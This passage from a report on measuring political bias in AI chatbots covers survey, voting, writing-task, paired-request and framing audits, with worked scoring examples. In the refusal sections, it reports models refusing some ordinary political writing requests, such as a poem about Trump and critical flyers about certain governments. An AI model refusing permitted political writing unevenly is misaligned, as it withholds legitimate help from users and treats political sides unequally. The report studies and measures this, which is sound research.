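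This supports the earlier finding by Faulborn and colleagues that tuned models lean further left than their base versions. It is less clear that the base models were centrist. Qwen's base version gave conservative answers to 46% of the questions, about what random guessing would produce. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked whichever option came first. Reversing the options exposes that habit, but not a tendency to support every proposal, which could also place a model near the centre if the survey mixes liberal and conservative proposals. Tuning may have created the lean, or made the models' answers coherent enough for an existing lean to show.

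The researchers also say that tuning makes the models' views more consistent, because the variance of the answers fell in all three models, from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama. But this is the same leftward shift measured a second time, since the variance depends only on the share of conservative answers. That share was 26% for Llama's base version, which gives a variance of 4 × 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.77. Tuning lowered the share to 17%, so the variance had to fall too.

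### Votes in three European parliaments

American surveys can't show where a model would stand in a country with ten parties. Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They removed the introductory arguments, which might sway a model, and asked each model to vote on the proposed action alone. The models were mostly small and are now old. The best known include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

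To turn votes into positions, they fitted a regression that predicts each party's economic and social scores in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey from its voting record. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its scores with a regression fitted to the others, the predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in scores. They then applied the regression to the models' votes.

The models came out on the centre-left in all three countries, but the two measures differ in the details. In the Netherlands, the models agreed most often with left-wing and progressive parties, but the regression gave them social scores of about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats than to the most progressive parties, which scored 1 to 2. The regression was fitted to fewer than 15 parties, so it may work poorly for a model that votes like none of them. Raw agreement has the same weakness here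 as in the UN votes, because a model that approves most motions will agree with whichever parties do the same. Auditors should therefore report how often each model and party voted yes.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name changes a model's vote. They presented the same motion first with no sponsor and then as each party's proposal. If a model supports 60 of 100 unattributed motions but only 45 when they carry a certain party's name, its score for that party is −15%. The clearest negative scores went to right-wing parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less often when they carried a right-wing party's name. The wording of the motion stayed the same, so its content can't explain the change. The name might still be evidence of what the sponsor intends, as it would be for a human legislator.

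Newer models show a similar partisan difference in how they respond to politicians' social media posts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (November 2026) measured models' support for and opposition to such posts in several countries. For the United States, most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. Counting support and opposition separately also distinguishes a neutral model from one that takes both sides. For Russia, GPT-5.6 supported 4% of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17%, but supported 42% of the opposition's posts and opposed 2%. Few people would want a model to even out those figures before they had considered what the posts said.

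## Testing ordinary requests, alone and in opposed pairs

Votes and survey answers show which side a model picks when it has to choose. Users more often ask for an essay, a speech or a summary, and many don't say which side the text should take. To test such requests, some researchers give a model many writing tasks on many issues and record which side each text takes. Others send it two opposite requests and compare the replies.

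### Building a test from real requests

Paul Röttger, who led the study of how unstable compass scores are, also led the work on *IssueBench*, a collection of 2.49 million English prompts. The final version appeared in April 2026. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They took the opening messages of conversations from five datasets, 1.77 million in all, and removed those that were not in English or were plainly about something else, such as programming. That left about 408,000.
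2. GPT-4 picked out 32,100 messages that touched on politics.
3. A clustering program sorted similar messages into 396 groups. The researchers discarded spam and other unsuitable groups and named one issue for each of the remaining 212, such as "the legalization of marijuana".
4. GPT-4 found 8,700 requests for help with writing among the political messages. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each request with a blank and deleted any slant, which produced 3,916 different templates. They kept the users' spelling, so one template asks for a "poeem".
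5. The researchers put every issue into every template in three versions: a neutral one, one that calls the issue a good thing and one that calls it a bad thing.

A model judge then sorts each reply into one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. If at least half of a model's replies on an issue fall into one category, the model has a clear tendency on that issue.

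These prompts are much closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire. They are not a representative sample of what the public asks, because many of the conversations come from websites where people tried out or compared models, and those people were probably more technical than most.

### What models write when nobody picks a side

In 2024 and 2025, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates to test ten models, including GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was favourable on 67, unfavourable on 44 and neutral on 69.

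Some of these tendencies are desirable, because the list includes 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, that don't call for a balanced essay. But GPT-4o mini also wrote very favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

The wording of the topics may explain part of this pattern. GPT-4o mini was most neutral on topics such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which are worded as subjects for debate, and most favourable on topics such as "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which are worded as goals. An essay on "the ethics of carbon taxes" might have been more balanced.

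Models mostly wrote for the side the user asked for. GPT-4o mini did so consistently on 167 issues when the prompt was favourable and on 197 when it was critical, though it often added the other side's points without being asked. But across the ten models, the more often a model wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on request (correlation −0.58).

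The comparison with American voters on 20 issues, mentioned earlier, used the views of Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a US website where people vote on policy questions. The researchers scored each group's position on an issue as support minus opposition, from −1 to +1. On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by 0.27 and from Republicans' by 0.77. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models were at about −0.5. In the final version of the paper, the models were more extreme than either party's voters on eight issues, down from ten in the earlier version. The website's users are volunteers, so they may not represent either party well.

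Models from different companies had very similar tendencies. The clearest exceptions concerned China. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were usually neutral about the country's internet restrictions, while the other models were critical. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) adapted the test to 60 issues from American and Chinese news and asked for the texts in both English and Chinese. They concluded that auditors have to measure political bias separately for each language and context.

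### A Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method to the Swedish parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice websites, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They translated 77 *IssueBench* templates into Swedish. With three versions of each prompt, that made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. They collected the replies between 30 July and 12 August.

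The table shows how many of the 107 proposals produced a clear tendency when the prompt was in its neutral version.

| Model | In favour | Neutral | Against | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 31 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

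Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), suggests more neutrality than the table does. Only GPT usually wrote balanced texts. DeepSeek wrote one-sided texts on more than a third of the proposals, and it places in the middle because its results are averaged over proposals that favour different parties.

To compare models, Bruinsma and colleagues gave each text a score from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against), left out refusals and took the average. Asked 77 times about introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused 3 times. Its position is therefore

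(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 compared with −0.03 for the others. It was more supportive of deporting people with dual citizenship, banning burqas in public and sentencing teenagers to life in prison.

### When a neutral request already leans

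No model's responses were mainly opposed to any of the 107 proposals, although the list includes leaving the EU, leaving NATO, lowering taxes and introducing a wealth tax. The most likely reason is the wording of the prompts. One of the prompts that Bruinsma and colleagues describe as neutral is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and most human writers would respond by arguing for the euro. The researchers accept that the wording and choice of proposals may explain the lack of opposition.

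The same problem appears in their own results. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on a progressive proposal, adding a third legal gender, and +0.79 on a conservative one, repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The models were therefore at least partly agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed, much as they approved most resolutions in the UN test.

Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 on the two proposals. Because it opposed one and supported the other, a habit of agreeing can't explain its conservative lean on gender. The evidence for such a lean on crime and migration is weaker. Most of the proposals where Grok stood out call for stricter rules, and a habit of agreeing could explain its support for them, since Grok wrote one-sided texts in favour of more proposals than any other model, regardless of the proposals' politics.

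The comparison with parties has a different weakness. The voting advice websites place each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, never at 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its average distance from a party would be 1 if the party always answered mildly and 2 if it always answered strongly. The model would look closest to the party with the mildest answers, even though it had taken no side.

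The real distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall in that range. The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, though the Moderates were almost equally close to Grok, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. It would be more informative to report how often each model took the same side as each party, and how often it took no side.

The researchers limited replies to about 1,024 tokens and kept texts that were cut off, so some essays may have lost a counterargument near the end. They had also not finished checking the model judge's labels against human labels.

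### Sending the same request from both sides

Testing with opposed pairs avoids much of the problem of finding neutral wording, because each request openly takes a side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known version. Anthropic published it in November 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

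Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. In one pair, the user asks about healthcare policy from a Democratic perspective and then from a Republican one. The nine types of task include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- **Even-handedness** compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
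- **Opposing perspectives** is the share of replies that acknowledge the other side, for example with a caveat.
- **Refusals** is the share of requests that the model declines.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
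| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The comparison was uneven because Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without them. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed in much the way the test rewards. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with the system prompt used in ChatGPT.

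Llama's low score depends partly on what counts as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Llama's score was noticeably different when GPT-5 was the grader. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

### Which side gets the worse answer

An even-handedness score does not show which side a model favours. A model that scores 94% handles about 81 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly. If 41 of those favour the left and 40 the right, the model is slightly erratic. If all 81 favour the left, it has a consistent political bias but gets the same score. An auditor should therefore publish how many uneven pairs favour each side.

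Refusals also need to be tested in opposed pairs. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a case from April 2023, when ChatGPT wrote a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. By early May it would write both. In a more recent example, GPT-5.5 responded unequally to requests to criticise Christianity and Islam.

Suppose a model refuses 10 of the 200 requests in a set of 100 pairs. Its refusal rate is 5% whether it refused both requests in five pairs or refused ten conservative requests and no liberal ones. If refusals were equally likely on each side, ten independent refusals would all fall on one side with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

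Counting refusals can miss bias, since a model can comply with both requests and still write a reluctant, heavily qualified essay for one side. The opposing-perspectives measure counts those qualifications, but it too is an average over all replies. A model that adds caveats to every conservative essay and no liberal one would score 50%, better than any model in Anthropic's table.

### Five versions of one question

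OpenAI published its own test a month before Anthropic did. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, two have a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two are emotionally charged. GPT-5 gave each reply an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), taking into account the five kinds of biased behaviour described earlier.

The models gave nearly objective answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, usually because the model offered political opinions as its own, covered one side more than the other or repeated the user's heated language. Among the older models, o3 scored no worse than 0.138 and GPT-4o no worse than 0.107. The severity of those scores is hard to judge because even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

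Strongly charged liberal questions affected the models more than strongly charged conservative ones. The models may be more likely to go along with liberal users, but the paired questions differ in more than their political slant. The mild liberal question about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mild conservative one asks about the harms of an open border. An explanation of people's motives would differ from a list of harms even if the model had no political lean.

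OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses show political bias. These conversations don't come in matched pairs, so the estimate could miss slightly weaker essays for conservatives as easily as uneven refusals.

### When opposite requests deserve different answers

Accuracy and balance can also conflict in paired tests, because one of Anthropic's task types involves asking what research supports a position. A hypothetical pair is "What research shows that humans are causing recent warming?" and "What research shows that natural cycles are causing it?" An accurate model would cite much strong evidence for the first and very little for the second. A grader looking for similar strength of evidence would mark that model down, but could pass one that exaggerated the case for natural cycles.

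Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That limit is sensible, but someone has to decide where consensus ends, and the company that builds the model also chooses the topics.

Unequal refusals can also be justified. In the *IssueBench* tests, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused favourable prompts on 24 issues and critical prompts on 4. The issues included white supremacy and murder, so the gap was probably justified in large part. The same gap across ordinary party disputes would be a serious fault.

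An auditor can deal with this by sorting the pairs before collecting replies, using Stray and colleagues' division between questions that need an accurate answer and questions that need a balanced one. Requests to promote violence or hatred should not count towards the political score. People will disagree about some of the sorting, but they can see it and recalculate the result.

### Developers who grade themselves

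Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own tests, chose their own standards and used their own models as graders. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026), a commentary on one of Anthropic's safety reports, complains that most of the report is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

The choice of what to measure matters more than self-grading, which does not make the results wrong. Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time. But Anthropic tested whether Claude helps both sides when asked, which it had already trained Claude to do. OpenAI built its evaluation for both training and testing, and a model trained to meet one grader's standard of objectivity may improve more on the test than elsewhere.

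Outsiders can rerun Anthropic's test because the company released the requests and grading instructions with its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. Other developers can also train models on this material, which would make future scores harder to interpret.

Anthropic has continued to report results on political bias in 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives the April scores as 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can still detect a model that gets much worse, but it is no longer much help in identifying the fairest of the good ones. In later system cards, which also describe changes in words, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives, and Sonnet 5 similar to its predecessors on bias.

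### A newspaper's test in thirty words

In June 2026 The Washington Post ran a test that the developers had not designed. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and requested answers of no more than 30 words. Schaul labelled each answer by hand as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

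OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but gave left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, also gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

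OpenAI and Google told The Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. A critic who reran the test on two of the models found that the instructions mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
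| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the standing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Few Republicans say yes, so a model that argues only against conquest isn't taking the Democrats' side. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which helped its score for balance, although many people would count it as a flaw. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party's supporters favoured the answer usually associated with their side.

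But an answer can mention both sides and still favor one. When the critic graded the remaining answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Claude's favored the left at least somewhat. The word limit and the choice of questions therefore explain much of the one-sidedness The Post found, but not all of the leftward lean.

The Swedish study also suggests that the format affects the results. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of the six in The Post's test and the most balanced in Sweden, where it could write several hundred words. The countries, questions and possibly the model versions also differed, so the change can't be attributed to length alone. Very short answers are still worth testing because people ask for them, but an auditor should report them separately from long ones.

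Grok's results are easier to reconcile. It was more conservative than most of its competitors in both tests, but it leaned left when the Post compared it with an even split between left and right.

### Scoring one pair

Suppose an auditor asks a model for a short persuasive paragraph in favour of requiring photo ID at polling stations, and then for one against. The invented reply in favour is:

> Supporters of photo ID say it would make voters more confident in the result. Most adults already carry a suitable card. But some citizens don't have one, and researchers have found very little impersonation at polling stations. Any such law should therefore come with free cards.

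The reply against is:

> No citizen should lose the vote for lack of a plastic card. Photo ID laws fall hardest on people who are old, poor or disabled, and they prevent a fraud that almost never happens. States should spend the money on accurate voter rolls instead.

The stance scores below use the Swedish scale, where +2 is entirely for photo ID and −2 is entirely against it.

| Measure | Reply in favour | Reply against | Comparison |
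|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No | Equal |
| Length | 45 words | 44 words | Almost equal |
| Argues for the requested side | Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Acknowledges the other side | Yes | No | Unequal |
| Stance | +1 | −2 | Sum of −1; equal commitment gives 0 |

The first three measures show no problem. The stance scores show that the model argued less firmly for photo ID than against it. One reason is the caveat, which takes up a third of the favourable paragraph and makes the opponents' case. The model also attributed the main argument for photo ID to "supporters", but stated the arguments against it as fact. A careful grader would mark the pair as uneven, in favour of the side against photo ID.

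Both replies might pass under OpenAI's method because the user asked for a single side, and the method penalises one-sided coverage only when the user has not asked for it.

The caveat about impersonation may well be accurate, so the model could keep it and add one to the opposing paragraph, such as the fact that most adults already have a suitable card. Deleting the first caveat or adding a second would bring the sum of the stance scores closer to zero, but only adding one would leave both readers better informed.

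A single uneven pair could be an accident, so the auditor runs many. If 40 of 200 pairs are uneven, with 34 favouring the left and 6 the right, the even-handedness score is 80% and the net lean is (34 − 6) / 200, or 14 percentage points to the left. A model with 20 uneven pairs on each side would also score 80%, but its net lean would be zero.

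## Measuring framing

Stance scores don't record whether a balanced essay on immigration is mostly about wages or mostly about crime, so auditors measure framing separately.

### What a frame is

Most researchers start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), where framing means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient in a text, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement or recommend a remedy. During the Cold War, for example, American news often presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

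Framing can change people's decisions without changing any facts. Entman cites an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the certain programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

A frame also depends on what it leaves out. According to Entman, the two main options in American news before the 1991 Gulf War were war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and negotiation was hardly mentioned. An auditor can't find such an omission by reading the text alone, so measuring framing usually requires other texts for comparison.

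Entman warns researchers not to add up positive and negative terms as if each influenced readers equally. A frame in a text also may not affect readers, because they bring their own ideas to it. The measures below therefore describe texts and are only weak evidence of persuasion.

### The standard list of frames

To compare framing across issues, researchers need categories that fit all of them. The usual list comes from Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*. It has 15 categories:

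- economics
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- legality and constitutionality
- policy prescription and evaluation
- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public opinion
- politics
- external regulation and reputation
- other

These categories cover only part of Entman's definition. A headline about immigrants and wages gets the economic label whether it says wages rise or fall, so the label shows which aspect the writer selected but not how the writer judged it. Researchers therefore usually measure sentiment as well.

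In *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had people label the frames in several thousand news articles on three policy issues. Researchers can use collections like this to train automatic labellers and check them against human judgement.

### From headlines to numbers

A typical framing audit has five steps:

1. Ask the model for many texts on one issue in a fixed format. Headlines are popular because they are short and have to pick an angle.
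2. Label each text with one or more frames, by hand or with a language model.
3. Extract the people, organisations and places that the texts name. If the Supreme Court accounts for 60 of 400 mentions, its prominence is 15%.
4. Score the sentiment towards each name. "Police condemn attack on mosque" is a negative headline, but it isn't negative about the mosque.
5. Compare the results with those from reference texts.

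Researchers need reference texts, most obviously news coverage, to judge whether 30% economic headlines is a lot. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) pairs real articles with machine-written ones for this comparison. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) tracks major publishers across the political spectrum and separates which stories they cover from how they cover them. Bias in how a story is covered matters more in an audit of ordinary chatbot requests, because users usually choose the topic themselves. However, news outlets have slants of their own, so the choice of outlets affects the reference point.

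### The headline study of 2024

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined these steps in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked eleven open models, all long since surpassed by newer models, to write news headlines on political topics such as reproductive rights and climate change.

The first step was to measure stance by comparing each model's headlines with two reference sets, one supporting a position and one opposing it. A model was scored as leaning towards the side whose headlines were more similar to its own. This avoids asking the model for an opinion, but the result depends on how well each set represents its side.

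They then separated content, meaning the frames a model used and the people and institutions it mentioned, from style, meaning the sentiment of its wording towards them. Two models could therefore agree on abortion rights while one wrote about court rulings and the other about women's health, or mention the same politician but describe him or her more warmly in one case than the other.

The models' political leanings varied by topic, tending to be more liberal on reproductive rights and more conservative on immigration. Even models that agreed on an issue stressed different details. Larger models weren't reliably more neutral, and models from the same family could differ. The headlines were often about the United States. These results no longer describe current chatbots, but later studies have kept the method.

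### Where a compass and a framing measure disagree

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, combined the headline method with the Political Compass Test. They gave 13 models an adapted version of the test in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. For the framing analysis, four models wrote 1,000 supportive and 1,000 opposing headlines on each of 11 topics in each language, about 440,000 in total. The topics included blasphemy laws, the death penalty and the rights of religious minorities.

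Most models scored as left-wing and libertarian on the compass, but Nadeem and colleagues report that the models' framing was more authoritarian in the regional languages. If so, a compass score is a misleading guide to how a model would write about politics in Pashto.

The evidence for this contrast is weak, because none of the framing measures tests for authoritarianism. The closest evidence is that models with more authoritarian compass scores tended to mention state institutions, such as the Supreme Court, in Urdu headlines about minority rights. Such a mention isn't necessarily authoritarian, since a headline can mention the Supreme Court because it protected a minority. The paper also reports the compass results inconsistently, stating in one place that GPT models moved to the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages and in another that answers in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi moved to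 the authoritarian right. Some of the apparent disagreement between the compass and framing results may be a difference between languages.

The framing data are more convincing when they show differences that a compass test can't detect. On the death penalty, for example, Claude and Gemini relied on moral framing, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek treated it more as a policy question.

The results for tone are harder to interpret. Headlines about abortion, blasphemy laws and the death penalty were overwhelmingly negative, but a headline about the death penalty may be negative about the execution or about the murder. Because the researchers asked for equal numbers of headlines for and against, the tone also doesn't show which side a model would take if the user didn't specify one.

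### The distance between two frame distributions

Suppose an auditor collects 100 headlines on immigration from a set of newspapers and 100 from each of two models, then labels each headline with one main frame. The figures are invented.

| Main frame | Newspapers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Crime and punishment | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Fairness and equality | 15% | 35% | 10% |
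| Legality | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 10% |

A simple measure of the difference between two distributions *p* and *q* is the total variation distance:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*f*) − *q*(*f*)|,

summed over all frames *f*. For model A this is ½ × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.25, so a quarter of its headlines would need a different frame to match the newspapers.

Model B is also 0.25 from the newspapers, although it writes about crime five times as often as model A. The formula drops the sign of every difference, and the frames have no inherent left-to-right order, so the auditor has to assign one. If crime frames count as +1 (right), fairness frames as −1 (left) and the rest as 0, model A scores −0.15 − 0.20 = −0.35 relative to the newspapers and model B scores 0.25 + 0.05 = +0.30.

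Those weights are a guess about how people use the frames, and some headlines don't fit it. "Immigrants less likely to be jailed than citizens" uses a crime frame but helps immigrants, while "New amnesty unfair to those who waited" uses a fairness frame and doesn't. A better method is to estimate the weights from texts whose position on immigration is known. If crime frames make up 40% of speeches by legislators who want less immigration and 15% of speeches by those who want more, crime could get a weight of +0.25, the difference between the two shares. The direction of the resulting score is defined only relative to those legislators, in that country and period.

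A distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Two samples of 100 headlines from the newspapers' own distribution would typically be about 0.11 apart, and two samples of 1,000 about 0.035. An auditor can find the distance expected by chance by splitting the reference headlines into random halves, and should report it next to the model's distance.

### Errors in frame labelling

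People often disagree about frames. Five of the annotators who labelled the Media Frames Corpus averaged between 2.4 and 3.7 frames per article, so some saw frames that others did not. Agreement on an article's main frame reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was after a second round on the disputed articles, in which annotators could see the earlier choices, so independent agreement was probably lower.

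Random labelling errors make a model look closer to its reference texts than it is. If a labeller replaces a fifth of all labels with frames drawn at random, the expected distance in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

Systematic labelling errors can create an apparent difference in framing where none exists. For example, a labeller that links Republicans with crime might label the headline "Republicans propose new border rules" as crime but label the same headline about Democrats as legal. Swapping the party names and labelling the headline again would reveal this error.

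Nadeem and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label frames and report agreement with human checkers at a kappa above 0.7. They describe the checked sample as 20% of the headlines but give its size as 2,200, which is about half a percent of the total. Because they allowed several frames per headline, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and an auditor would have to rescale them before using the distance formula above.

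### Changing only the name

A name-swap test avoids frame labels. The auditor changes only the name in a fixed sentence, as Chen and colleagues did with the sponsors of motions, and checks whether the model's judgement changes. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, January 2026) reports the largest such audit, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The audit used the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories, and was run in English, Russian and Chinese.

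GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, each with a gap for the name and enough information to settle the answer. In one sentence, X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for verification, so X is not credible, whether X is Sweden or Algeria.

The score takes three calculations:

1. Give each possible label a weight *w*, positive for favourable labels and negative for unfavourable ones. The raw score *s* of a name in a sentence is Σ *w* × *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to each label.
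2. Subtract the average raw score of all names in that sentence and divide by their standard deviation: δ = (*s* − μ) / σ.
3. Average δ over all the sentences in a task, then over the tasks.

A score above zero means a name gets more favourable labels than the average name in the same sentences. It doesn't show that the model chose a wrong label. Suppose the unfavourable label is correct for some sentence, and the model gives it a probability of 95% for the average politician, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A politician at 96% scores −1 on that sentence, although the model labels both correctly.

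Politicians from the left to the centre averaged +0.040, and right-wing and far-right politicians averaged −0.052. Some individuals scored much further from zero, such as Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63), Marine Le Pen (−0.52), Jacinda Ardern (+0.55) and Joe Biden (+0.37). When the models judged politicians' intentions, they gave far-right politicians labels such as "populism" and "lobbying", but when they judged leadership, far-right politicians did slightly better than the rest.

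The gap between women (+0.075) and men (−0.019) was about as large as the gap between left and right. If the left-wing names included more women than the right-wing names, gender could account for some of the political difference. Measuring the left-right gap separately for men and women would help check this.

Larger models had stronger biases, with an average absolute score of 0.105 compared with 0.076 for smaller ones. Elbouanani and colleagues also report that instruction tuning reduced bias without changing its direction. The second finding is less certain because they give the same two figures, 0.346 and 0.432, for two different quantities, and in one sentence they describe the base models as less biased. The comparisons also appear to pool politicians with countries and companies, so they don't establish that larger models are more biased against the right in particular. They also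 don't contradict the survey results in which tuned models moved left, since a model can express more left-wing opinions while relying less on names when it classifies a sentence.

The sentences are artificial, but for two versions of Llama 3 70B their scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.98 with scores from real news, tweets and fact-checks. GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the real sentences to remove details that revealed the name, so they resemble the artificial sentences more than ordinary text would. The audit also covered only classification, and a model that labels Le Pen unfavourably may still write about her even-handedly.

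### Swapping the countries in a conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, August 2026) uses name swaps to study models' written answers. It describes invented attacks by one country on another, then swaps the attacker and the victim. Everything else stays the same, including the year and made-up place names such as Eastville. If a model calls the attack an "invasion" in one version and a "security operation" in the other, only the countries or the model's ordinary inconsistency can explain the difference.

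The researchers measured that inconsistency with control pairs, which were either fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. The main pairs were countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored five kinds of difference from 0 to 3, including whether the answers used loaded wording, how serious they made the harm sound, and how they assigned responsibility.

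All seven open-weight models treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls. They included Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5. Framing showed the largest increase over the controls in six of the seven, by 0.31 points on average. Scores for differences in the depth of argument were the highest overall, but they were nearly as high when the countries were fictional. Without controls, an auditor would have concluded that the countries' names affected argument most.

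China and Taiwan had the highest average total, 5.33 out of 15. Like an even-handedness score, this total doesn't show which side the models favoured, so the Claude judge recorded that separately.

### Criticising leaders at home and abroad

Uneven framing can start with whether a model agrees to write a critical text. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six companies, including one model from Meta. The board reviews Meta's content decisions, and The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes that Meta funds it.

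The board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, and 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Limericks without criticism counted as refusals, so the figures include some favourable poems.

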